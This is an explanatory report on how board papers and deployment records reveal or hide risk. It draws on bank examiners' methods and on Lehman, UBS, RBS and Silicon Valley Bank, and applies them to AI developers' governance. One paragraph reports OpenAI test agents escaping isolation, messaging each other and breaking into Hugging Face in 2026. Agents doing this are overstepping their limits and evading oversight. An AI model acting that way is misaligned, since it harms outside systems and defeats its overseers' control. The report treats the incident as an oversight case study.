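# Board papers, management information and deployment decision records at AI developers

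## Boards, their papers, and the officials who read them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each time such a company finishes a model, someone has to decide whether to put it into use. By then, staff have usually produced test results, risk assessments, recommendations, objections and an approval. Most of these papers never leave the company. Banks produce similar papers about their lending and trading, but government officials have the legal power to read them, and they use it. Bank supervision is therefore a sensible place to learn what such papers can reveal and how much of the supervisors' method would carry over to a company whose main risk comes from a model rather than from loans.

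### What a board does, and how it finds things out

A board of directors answers for a company's overall direction. It appoints the chief executive, sets the strategy and oversees the managers, but it does not run the business from day to day. Some directors are executives of the company. The outside directors are not employees, and they see the business mainly through meetings and papers. *Corporate and Risk Governance* (2019), a handbook for inspectors from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes how the board and management divide the work. It says the board holds management to account for meeting its objectives within the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk the board has agreed to accept. Directors should also offer "credible challenge" by questioning a proposal, and opposing it if necessary, before the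 board decides.

Directors learn most of what they know from the people they oversee, which makes oversight difficult. They rely on management information, the figures and reports that a company produces for its own managers and directors. At a bank, this includes figures on overdue loans and available cash. At an AI developer, it would include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities or a count of security incidents. Before each meeting, staff condense this information into a board pack, the set of papers that goes to the directors, and always leave something out.

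The OCC accepts that information for boards must be condensed. It wants boards to see trends and variances instead of raw data, and suggests summaries of one or two pages for directors overwhelmed by technical detail. It also recommends ways to reduce directors' dependence on management. Directors should get the papers early enough to ask for more, and should also hear from risk staff, auditors and outside experts. Auditors should periodically check the reports the board receives. Directors should be able to talk to employees directly, so that the information they get is not "overly filtered". If the papers don't contain enough information for an informed decision, the OCC advises postponing the decision, which is a demanding standard for a company with a launch date.

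Boards have little time, so they hand detailed work to committees. A risk committee oversees the company's risks and reports to the full board. The OCC favours delegation because a small group can go deeper and may talk more candidly. But delegation also means that information is condensed a second time, because the other directors rely on the committee's account of what it saw.

Minutes are the official record of a board or committee meeting. The OCC expects them to record who attended, how each director voted or abstained, what the board reviewed and discussed, what it did and what it left for later. They should also include everything the directors received. The minutes should show that directors were "fully informed about the relevant facts", deliberated carefully and challenged management when necessary, so a bare list of resolutions would not be enough.

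Board minutes can have legal consequences for directors. At some American savings institutions, the law presumes that a director who attended a meeting agreed to what the board did there, unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention or the director files a written dissent. Shareholders who sue may also obtain the minutes. Directors can review and amend the draft before they approve it, so the final minutes are an account agreed after the meeting by people with an interest in how it reads.

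### Examiners

An examiner is an official of a bank supervisor who inspects a bank and its records. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* states that examiners may review all the books and records of a bank the Federal Reserve supervises, and that this authority "extends to all documents". The Federal Reserve examines a small community bank at one point in time and monitors it remotely between examinations. For a large bank, it relies more heavily on a dedicated team that monitors the bank continuously and selects particular subjects for closer review. Examiners do part of this work on the bank's premises.

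Banks also send supervisors returns, which are statements and reports in a set form. Every bank answers the same questions in the same format, so a supervisor can compare one bank with another. But a return contains only what the form asks for. It can give the size of a loss without showing whether managers saw it coming, who warned them, or which safer course they turned down. The bank wrote its internal papers for its own use, often before anyone knew how things would turn out, and an examiner can also check whether they agree with the return.

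Another reason to read a bank's internal papers is that banks can change their positions very quickly. The Federal Reserve responded to this in the mid-1990s by putting more weight on how a bank manages its own risks. According to its manual, periodic checks of individual transactions cannot keep pace with "moment-to-moment changes" in those risks. Because a position may have changed by the time an official looks at it, it is more useful to know whether the bank itself notices and reacts. The evidence for that is largely in internal reports and minutes. American supervisors even give a bank's management its own rating, which according to the OCC depends on the ability of directors and managers to identify, measure, monitor and control risk.

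Frontier AI developers have no standing teams of examiners, although some laws now oblige them to disclose how they handle safety. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary arrangement at OpenAI. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company has brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its models and safeguards, partly in a secure environment on site. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what they may see "based on what each evaluation needs": model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The list does not include board papers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its published findings, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These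 assessors may well learn more about the models than an examiner could, but they work under an agreement with the company and lack an examiner's statutory right of access.

### What a developer decides when it deploys a model

A deployment decision, or go/no-go decision, is the decision whether to put a model into use, inside the company or outside it. The public sees external deployments, when a model appears in an app or other businesses can start building on it. The company usually also decides who gets access, which abilities to restrict, what monitoring to run and whether to wait for more tests.

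Internal use is easier to overlook. Staff may use a new model to write code or run experiments well before any release, and without a launch, it may not be obvious that anyone made a decision. Internal use still matters because the model may work close to sensitive systems and with fewer restrictions than it would have for customers.

A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's main one is the Preparedness Framework. As described by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group and persistent critic of the company, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a model reaches the "critical" level in an area such as cyber operations, the framework calls for further development to stop. In May 2026 OpenAI published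 a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the first framework applies to models in internal use, while the second is largely about external deployment. Which framework someone reads therefore affects whether they think an internal deployment needed approval.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to tell outsiders about the model's tests and safeguards, and the company chooses what goes in. The deployment file contains all the papers behind one deployment decision, including the recommendations and objections that the people deciding had in front of them. A system card may accurately summarise the tests in that file and still leave out an argument about whether those tests were good enough.

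### How the main developers' boards are arranged

OpenAI has two boards. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose). OpenAI's *Our structure* dates this arrangement to October 2025, two years after an earlier board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, but the two boards have mostly the same members. Bret Taylor chairs both, and Altman sits on both. David Vélez and Robin Vince have since joined both boards.

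The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. Both sit on the Foundation's board and are non-voting observers on the Group's. The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety at both bodies, including deployment decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, it can require safeguards, including halting a release, and Kolter has testified in court that it twice formally requested a delay. The same group found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. If it has none, its part-time members must rely heavily on what the company sends them.

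Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a single board of seven seats. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026, before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted four seats for the trust (one vacant), two for ordinary shareholders and one for outside investors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, hold the ordinary shareholders' seats. The listing documents keep the trust's majority but give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on those documents, adds that the board has a safety and risk committee made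 up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The trust's power in a real dispute is less clear. It can elect and remove its own directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to dismiss Amodei. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust's choice of seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote, needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. If that is right, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

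Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company with a conventional board. Shareholders elect all the directors, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have the decisive say because they held just over half the votes as of 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet has no counterpart to the Foundation or the trust. Its Audit and Compliance Committee is mainly responsible for overseeing risk, and also oversees the company's accounts. Alphabet's directors must follow search, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI, so a doubt about one model probably has to pass through more layers of management to reach them, and they have less time to consider it.

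### What a record can show

The central question about records at AI developers is whether they show the reasoning behind a decision or only that the company followed a procedure. A risk committee's minutes might record that members received the safety assessment, discussed it and approved deployment. All of that may be true, but it doesn't explain why they approved. Other minutes might record that the head of testing wanted two more weeks, that the committee considered releasing the model without its riskiest feature, and that it released the full model because it judged a particular safeguard strong enough. The second decision might be worse than the first, but a reader can see what the committee weighed and check its reasoning.

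To answer it, a reader has to separate what people in the company knew, what they passed on, and what someone decided. When a warning turns up in a file after an accident, it may never have left the team that wrote it, it may have been passed up in a milder form, or the person with authority may have read it in full and accepted the risk. Saying that "the company" ignored the warning blurs these cases. Each is a different failure, if it is a failure at all, and the evidence for each is in different papers.

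In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an account that Not For Private Gain pieced together from public disclosures, a team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages, but did not grasp the significance. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July, after a repair, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. There is evidence of what some staff had seen and of a decision to carry on, but not of whether the person who approved the restart had heard about the messages in May, or whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about any of it. A record that began with the server crash would leave out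 the events of May and June, and the restart would look routine.

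## How bank examiners test what a board is told

To deal with records that begin too late or leave out an early warning, bank examiners choose the papers themselves, pick one risk, and follow it from the staff who measured it to the directors who should have heard about it. This is slow and covers only a small part of a bank's business at a time, but it can show where a warning stopped being passed on.

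### Choosing the papers

Examiners have a statutory right to a bank's records. In a Federal Register rule (2026), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, call this right a "visitorial" power, an old legal term for the authority to inspect an institution's affairs, and say the Supreme Court has supported a broad reading of it. A bank therefore cannot limit examiners to a summary written for them. It can also show them its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from others.

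Examiners send the bank a request list before they visit. To test what directors hear about one risk, the list would cover the board and committee packs for a chosen period, the minutes, the reports staff used to prepare the packs, the bank's limits and its log of breaches. It should also ask for an index of the regular reports on that risk, because an examiner who doesn't know that a report exists won't notice that it is missing. If the bank bought a large bond portfolio in March, the period should include January, because those papers show what managers thought before they had a purchase to defend.

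It makes sense to read the pack before the minutes, because the directors agreed the minutes in hindsight and an examiner who starts with them picks up the board's view of what was important. After reading the pack, the examiner can write down the questions a careful director ought to have asked, and then look for them in the minutes. If the questions are missing, that is a reason to ask further but not proof of a careless board, since minutes can leave out most of a discussion. The OCC wants unfinished business in the minutes, so the examiner can also check whether a report that directors requested in April had arrived by May.

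The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) is more specific about what examiners should look for at the largest banks. It covers American companies that own banks and have at least $100 billion in assets, and supervisors use it when they rate a company's governance and controls. The Federal Reserve expects directors to tell management what information they need, judge whether what they get is good enough, and ask for better if it isn't. Directors should also help set the agenda and make their own inquiries among staff between meetings, as the OCC advises too.

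Much of this shows in the minutes. If two years of minutes record no director sending a paper back or asking for a different figure, either the papers were excellent or the directors accepted whatever management gave them.

### Following one exposure to the board

Imagine a bank that holds many long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Every evening, its staff calculate how much the bank would lose if rates rose by one percentage point. The board has set a limit of $100 million on that loss. In a month with 20 working days, the figure is $84 million for the first 15. The bank then buys more bonds, and for the last five days the figure is $124 million.

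Managers receive a monthly average, which is (15 × 84 + 5 × 124) ÷ 20, or $94 million. The directors receive a coloured mark: green for an average below $95 million, amber for $95 million to $100 million, and red for anything higher.

| Document | Main readers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Daily risk report | Risk staff | $84 million for 15 days, then $124 million for five |
| Monthly risk report | Senior managers | An average of $94 million against a limit of $100 million |
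| Board pack | Risk committee | A green mark for interest-rate risk |
| Minutes | Directors, later examiners | "The committee noted the report" |

Every figure is correct, but the directors don't know that the exposure ended the month at $124 million, 24% above their limit. If it stays there, the next monthly mark will be red, but they will see it at least five weeks after the exposure first exceeded the limit. The Federal Reserve expects a risk committee to inquire into the causes and consequences of serious or persistent breaches, but this committee has no reason to do so because its paper shows a green mark.

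To test whether the board's information was true, the examiner works back from the green mark to the average, checks the arithmetic against the daily figures, and concludes that the mark has proper support. To find out what the board didn't see, the examiner has to work forward, starting from the $124 million on the last day and checking at each stage where that figure went. This shows that the figure disappeared when staff calculated the average.

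The examiner should then read the limit. If it applies every day, there were five days of breach that someone should have reported. If it applies to the monthly average, there was no breach, and the examiner should ask why the board accepted a limit that allows a week at $124 million. The examiner should also find out who chose the average, and when. A ten-year-old convention is probably a bad habit, but if the treasurer introduced it in the week of the bond purchase, the examiner will want to question the treasurer at length.

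International standards on risk data help to distinguish the possible faults. The financial crisis had revealed that many large banks could not quickly add up their potential losses. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree common rules, published principles known as BCBS 239. Among other things, they call for data that are accurate, complete and timely.

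The imaginary bank's figures are accurate because they match its positions, but they may be incomplete. If the system leaves out a subsidiary with another $12 million of exposure each day, the true average is $106 million and the mark should be red. If the committee meets three weeks after the end of the month, even a red mark comes late for an exposure that changes daily. An average could mislead directors even if it were accurate, complete and timely, so the Basel principles also ask for reports that are clear and useful to the people who receive them.

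Directors also hear things that are not in their papers. Suppose the chief risk officer tells the examiner that he warned the committee orally about the last week of the month. The examiner can ask for his speaking notes and any slides he showed, then ask each director separately what they remember. An open question such as "Where did the exposure stand at the end of the month?" works better than "Did you discuss interest-rate risk?", because any director can safely answer yes to the second.

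If several directors separately remember $124 million, the board probably knew, and the weakness is in the record. If they remember only that matters were under control, the risk officer may have softened the warning, or the directors may have heard what they preferred to hear. Interviews alone may not show which happened. Memories also change once a bank has lost money, so a note written at the time deserves more weight than a confident recollection.

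The OCC's handbook has about 30 pages of examination procedures on the board and management, but following them may produce a single paragraph. Examiners present their criticisms to the bank at an exit meeting and then in a written report. They issue a serious criticism as a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which the bank must correct and present to its board.

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo from the heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division, requires examiners to write matters requiring attention (MRAs) plainly enough for a typical bank employee to see what is wrong and how to fix it. "Board reporting on market risk should be more robust" would fail that test. A better version would state that the committee's report was green in a month when the exposure exceeded the limit on five days, and that future reports should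 give the highest daily figure and the number of days over the limit. The memo also requires that the criticisms examiners give at the exit meeting not differ materially from those in the examination report. Examiners check the risk officer's spoken and written accounts for the same consistency.

### What a regulator found in real board papers

Examination reports are normally confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what examiners find this way. One exception is the 2019 *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's company and markets regulator. It covered Australia's four major banks and three other large listed financial companies, AMP, IOOF and IAG, according to Bright Law's *ASIC report on director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk*. ASIC conducted 60 interviews with directors and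 executives and received more than 29,000 documents. It used its legal powers to compel production, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, so the companies could not just volunteer their best papers.

The review concentrated on compliance risk, the risk that a company breaks the rules that apply to it. This is closer to an AI developer's problem than the bond example is. A bank can express its interest-rate exposure in dollars every evening. Compliance risk has no obvious unit, and neither does the risk that a model helps someone attack a computer network, so someone has to decide what to count and how much is too much.

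ASIC found that management was operating outside the risk appetite the board had approved "all too often". The lawyers Biggins and Turnbull (2019) also report that boards did not engage substantively with their risk appetite statements, which may help explain this. If directors approve a statement but don't use it to question managers, going outside it has few consequences. The company's records could then contain a clear standard and clear evidence that the company was missing it, but no sign that anyone was concerned.

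Money Management's *ASIC urges companies improve compliance risk management* reports that ASIC also found important information about non-financial risk was often hidden in dense board packs. In the bond example, staff removed the warning before the directors could see it, whereas here the directors received it among many other pages. An examiner can prove that the warning reached them but not that they noticed it, and should be slow to conclude that the board knew about a risk because it was in the pack. ASIC wanted management to rank non-financial risks by importance in its reports. That would help directors, but it also gives managers more influence over what directors read first.

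Conventus Law (2019) notes that the report sampled only seven companies at one point in time, and that many of its themes repeated those of two earlier Australian inquiries into financial companies. According to King & Wood Mallesons, the report describes no specific failure at any of the seven. It is therefore good evidence that large, well-resourced companies had these reporting problems, but a reader can't use it to trace one warning to its consequences. ASIC evidently thought documents weren't enough, because it separately commissioned Kiel Advisory Group to review how directors and managers behave towards each other.

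### Do examiners reward paperwork?

Bankers have long complained that examiners mistake good paperwork for good management. A bank can take foolish risks while keeping detailed minutes and a policy for everything, and examiners can fault a prudent bank for keeping sparse records. The complaint has some merit, because banks learn to produce the documents that examiners praise, and records prepared more carefully for inspection reveal less about how a company really makes decisions.

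Supervisors also added to the material in board packs. According to McKinsey, when the Federal Reserve proposed its board guidance in 2017, it was trying to consolidate and clarify more than 170 expectations of boards spread across many supervisory letters. Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021) reports that, alongside the final version, the Federal Reserve reviewed 27 letters, revised 12, made nine inactive and left six unchanged.

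The changes of 2025 and 2026 go much further. The Federal Reserve issued new operating principles for its examiners in October 2025 and replaced them with a longer version in April 2026. In that version, Guynn and Williams tell examiners not to become "distracted" by giving too much attention to processes and documents that pose no material risk to a bank's soundness. Examiners can now issue an MRA on safety grounds only for significant harm to the bank's finances or a significant probability of it. Once a bank's internal auditors have confirmed that the bank has fixed a problem, examiners should normally accept their work instead of repeating it. Reviews that compare several large banks, the method ASIC used, now go ahead only if the Federal Reserve's deputy director of supervision decides that the benefits outweigh the costs.

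The OCC and FDIC put similar ideas into a binding rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for imprudent conduct if it has caused material financial harm, or could reasonably be expected to do so in foreseeable conditions. They may also issue one for a risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund or for a breach of banking law. For a lesser weakness, they can offer only a "supervisory observation". The bank decides whether to act on it, and examiners do not expect the bank to show it to the board.

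Suppose interest rates rise by four percentage points, roughly as they did in the United States in 2022. On a simple calculation, the imaginary bank would lose four times $124 million, or about $500 million. If it has $600 million of capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, an examiner would have a strong case for an MRA. If it has $6 billion, the loss would be about 8% of capital and the case would be harder to make. The board report is equally misleading in both cases, but in the second the examiner might be able to make only an observation about it, and the directors might never hear that it had misled them.

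In the Federal Register, the OCC and FDIC responded to critics of the rule. Some critics had argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match supervisory experience. Other critics feared that examiners would have to wait until it was too late. In response, the agencies cited Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after heavy losses on its bonds. They said that throughout 2022 examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates foreseeable and issued an MRA about the bank's exposure to it. That is a fair reading of the rule, but it is harder to know whether examiners would have issued the MRA.

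The changes address the complaint about pointless paperwork reasonably well, but they don't show that poor board reporting is harmless. Examiners keep their right to the records and can still read them in the same way. The OCC and FDIC now require examiners to base findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and to share that basis with the bank. Tracing a figure from the daily report to the board pack is a good way to meet that requirement.

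There is little evidence yet on results. Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reports that the Federal Reserve rated roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, up sharply from 2024. The Federal Reserve had changed the rating system, so the increase doesn't show that the banks had become better managed.

The new arrangements are also not yet settled. Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, still listed the OCC and FDIC rule as final in late November. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FDIC is reviewing its outstanding findings and will convert them into MRAs or close them. Another OCC proposal would separate substantive breaches of law from technical ones; Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026) gives the comment deadline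 as 1 October. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule and relies on guidance, which is easier to reverse.

Politics may have the opposite effect. In *Oversight Is Coming* (2026), Jones Walker expects more hearings and document requests from Congress after the Democrats won both chambers in November, but does not expect the president to sign new legislation.

A commenter on the OCC and FDIC rule pointed out that a large bank might cause or spread a problem without losing much money itself. The agencies replied that risk to the financial system is a separate matter from the soundness of one bank. That separation matters more for AI developers than for banks, because it would exclude much of what an examiner at a developer would be there to look for. If someone uses a model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients may suffer far more than the company that trained the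 model. An examiner who could act only on likely losses to the developer might have to treat a safety warning that never reached the board as a documentation problem.

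## What the boards of failing banks were told

After a large bank fails or nearly fails, a court, a regulator or the bank itself may publish an account of who knew what. Such accounts exist for Lehman Brothers, UBS, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which ran into trouble in 2007 and 2008, and for Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 under rules that regulators had written in response to the earlier crisis.

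Information failed in four ways at these banks. Sometimes nobody measured the risk. Sometimes staff measured parts of it in different places, but nobody had an accurate total. Sometimes a warning reached people with the authority to act, but they did nothing effective. Sometimes reports were misleading because managers had chosen a method or a date that made the risk look smaller. Lehman had at least three of these problems at once.

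### Warnings that reached the top

Lehman, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated for the bankruptcy court. His title was also "examiner", but he did not work for a bank supervisor. His team interviewed more than 250 people, reviewed about 35 million pages of documents and produced a report of 2,209 pages. Valukas summarised the findings for Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010).

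Lehman measured its risk every day and compared the result with a firm-wide limit. Valukas found that Lehman's models calculated the risk accurately and produced correct warnings. Lehman had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its main regulator, that the limit was a "binding constraint" that it could not exceed under any circumstances.

In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in the property company Archstone. Although it was clear beforehand that the deal would take the firm over its limit, managers went ahead and then raised the limit. By October Lehman was more than 20% above the new limit, and at the end of the year managers ended the breach by raising it again. In late 2006 they had also decided to disregard the cap on individual deals because it was making them lose profitable business, and by July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that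 exceeded it. That summer some executives began to worry about whether Lehman could fund all its commitments, and one of them, Ian Lowitt, remarked that this was why a firm has concentration limits.

It is harder to say when Lehman's directors knew about the breaches. Valukas says Lehman reported breaches to the board, but that the reports were "not always timely or in adequate detail". The Economist (2010), summarising his findings, wrote that directors were unaware of the breach for several months in 2007. Both can be true, because a bank can report a breach to its board too late for the directors to stop the deal that caused it.

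Valukas nevertheless found no "colorable" claim (one with enough evidence to put before a judge or jury) over investment decisions such as Archstone. Senior managers had knowingly exceeded the limits because they expected the deals to make money. They were wrong, but a bad business judgment made in the hope of profit is not enough for a lawsuit. The same evidence is more useful for understanding how a company weighs risk, because it shows that managers chose a deal they knew would break the limit.

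In the Bank of England's *HBOS Report Press Conference* (2015), regulators described HBOS, a British bank, as "at root a simple bank" that lent badly and relied on vulnerable funding. By 1 October 2008 it needed emergency money from the Bank of England. *The failure of HBOS plc*, the official review by the FCA and PRA, the two British financial regulators, places ultimate responsibility on the board. Advance HE, an organisation that works on university governance, summarises the review as finding that HBOS identified weaknesses but never addressed them, and that the board failed to determine its appetite for risk. This is a more basic problem than Lehman's, where the records at least show managers moving a limit. If directors never set a limit, staff can report a growing exposure every month without anyone having to call it a breach.

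The surviving records may not establish what HBOS's directors discussed. Mondaq's *Conflicting explanations around the collapse of HBOS* quotes a later review's complaint that board and committee minutes often had too little detail to give a definitive account, and that some were missing. The complaint appears amid criticism of the regulator's own record-keeping, so it is unclear how many of the poor minutes were the bank's.

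### Risks outside the calculation

Lehman also ran stress tests, which estimate how much a firm would lose in very bad conditions. By 2008 the tests covered a range of imagined and historical crises, but they left out many of Lehman's riskiest assets, including commercial property. The results Lehman shared with the SEC showed potential losses of less than $4 billion in every case. When staff added the missing assets as an experiment in 2008, the loss rose to $9.4 billion in one test and $13.4 billion in another.

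Valukas thought the official tests were meaningless at best, and at worst gave false comfort. They left the directors without information that might have led them to cut risk sooner. The results alone would have given a director no reason to worry, but Lehman's large property investments were no secret, and a director could have found the gap by asking which assets the tests covered.

In 2007 RBS took part in buying ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, found that the information RBS received from ABN AMRO in April that year amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS tried to get more non-public information but largely failed. The board still unanimously supported the acquisition, according to the passages quoted in *RBS and ABN Amro Due Diligence*. City A.M.'s *INVESTIGATION OF A BANK FAILURE* quotes the FSA's verdict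 that the checks were "clearly inadequate relative to the risks". The British government later put £45.5 billion of capital into RBS, according to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*.

The purchase was only one cause of RBS's failure. Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS* also lists losses on credit trading and the wider crisis among the FSA's explanations. But the decision is useful to readers of board papers because the bank had little evidence when it made it, and an honest board paper would have made that clear. The OCC's advice to postpone a decision when the information is inadequate would have applied here, though that advice is hard to follow in a competitive takeover.

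### An exposure nobody added up

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote down $18.7 billion in 2007 on investments linked to American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit). It reported another $19 billion of write-downs in the first quarter of 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), which supervised the bank, found that UBS did not know the extent and nature of its exposure to subprime and related markets until August 2007, when it was too late to take appropriate measures.

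Part of the explanation is probably that the investments were spread across several units. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, which describes the bank's 2008 report to shareholders, places some in the investment bank's interest-rate business and others in a portfolio run by the part that handled foreign exchange and cash. Dillon Read Capital Management, an asset manager inside UBS, also held some. Suppose three units each hold $10 billion of securities backed by home loans, and each reports them under its own heading. Each figure may be accurate and within the unit's limit, but no paper shows the combined $30 billion that would lose value if house prices fell.

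According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, some UBS staff were questioning Dillon Read's performance within six months of its launch in June 2006. UBS closed the unit in May 2007, and an internal audit found only afterwards that it had been delinquent in measuring and reporting its risks.

The shareholder report is a 45-page summary of a longer report that UBS sent to the Swiss commission. The bank's own general counsel and internal auditors prepared the longer report, with help from law firms and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. Another accounting firm, KPMG, judged the shareholder report a reasonable summary, but that doesn't show that the longer report was complete. The commission's own investigation is better evidence, and it supports the central point that the bank did not know its total exposure.

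### Figures chosen to look good

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a common way for an investment bank to borrow. The bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon. Because this is really a loan, the securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman accounted for one version, which it called Repo 105, as a sale instead. Assets left its balance sheet just before it reported its quarter-end figures, and it paid the cash back within seven to ten days.

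The purpose was to lower the firm's reported leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital. A firm with $25 billion of capital and $350 billion of assets has leverage of 14. If it moves $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet for the reporting date and uses the cash to repay other debts, it can report 12. Lehman moved about $50 billion at its peak, which lowered its reported net leverage by nearly two points. Lehman defined a change of one tenth of a point as material. Executives described the device in emails as a "gimmick" and a "drug we r on".

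Valukas found colorable claims that Lehman's public filings were misleading, because they presented the improved leverage without disclosing how Lehman had achieved it. He took no view on whether the accounting treatment was technically permissible. His testimony does not cover what the directors knew about Repo 105. Board papers that showed only the quarter-end figure would have misled them in the same way as investors. A director would have needed the mid-quarter balance sheet to find the problem.

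On 10 September 2008 Lehman announced a liquidity pool of about $41 billion. A liquidity pool is the cash, and assets it can quickly turn into cash, that a firm holds to meet sudden demands. An internal document for the previous day classed $24.7 billion as easy to turn into cash. Another $15 billion was not liquid at all, because Lehman had pledged it to the banks that processed its trades. By 12 September the amount classed as easy to turn into cash had fallen to $1.4 billion.

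Government officials had seen much of this. The SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put teams inside Lehman in March 2008 and received daily liquidity reports. The New York Fed designed two scenarios named "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light", after a rival that had nearly collapsed, and Lehman failed both, according to the extract in The Baseline Scenario's *A few words on Lehman* (2010). In June the SEC learned that Lehman was counting a $2 billion deposit at Citibank that it could not really use. By July the New York Fed knew of a $5 billion pledge to JPMorgan. Neither agency told the other at the time, although the two sums made up about 17.5% of the $40 billion liquidity pool. The SEC had also known about the breach of the risk limit since October 2007. It asked whether Lehman had escalated the breach properly, but took no further action.

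### Silicon Valley Bank under the newer rules

After 2008, American regulators required large banks to run liquidity stress tests and hold a buffer of liquid assets based on the results. A 2018 law and changes by the Federal Reserve raised the size at which banks faced stricter rules. The Federal Reserve estimates that this delayed heightened supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The bank's failure is therefore an imperfect test of the reforms, although some of the most relevant rules applied to it from July 2022, eight months before it failed.

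Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology and life science companies, many of them start-ups. They deposited so much money that the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and it invested much of the money in long-term bonds. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* compares it with other large banks at the end of 2022. Securities made up 55% of its assets, against an average of 25% at the other banks, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against 41%. But its main capital ratio was 12%, compared with 10% elsewhere, so it looked safer on that standard measure.

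The bank used two measures of interest-rate risk. The first estimated how a change in rates would affect its interest income over the next year. The second, the economic value of equity, estimated the effect on the value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. For a bank with many long-term bonds, higher rates could temporarily raise interest income while reducing the economic value of equity.

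The board's risk appetite statement included only the income measure, and only for a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. The bank had been breaching its limit on economic value on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, managers told the board's risk committee about these breaches, but there is no evidence that the full board knew. Warnings about a measure that the risk appetite statement omits can easily reach a committee without reaching the full board.

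In April 2022 managers changed an assumption in the model instead of reducing the risk. They assumed customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. When rates rise, cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank, and the longer they stay, the more this offsets losses on bonds. To see how much difference the assumption can make, suppose a bank owns assets worth $200 billion and owes depositors the equivalent of $180 billion, so its economic value is $20 billion. If rates rise by one point, the assets lose 4% of their value, or $8 billion.

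| Assumption about deposits | Fall in the value of what the bank owes | Net loss | Loss as a share of economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leave sooner | 2%, or $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion | 22% |
| Customers stay longer | 3%, or $5.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 13% |

If the limit is 15%, the bank is no longer in breach, even though it has sold no bonds. Silicon Valley Bank had a consultant's study and some in-house analysis to back its change, but the Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported. The deposits had arrived recently, there was little historical data, and rising rates usually make customers move their money sooner. In March the bank had also begun to remove hedges, contracts that would have protected it if rates kept rising, because it was more worried about losing income if rates fell.

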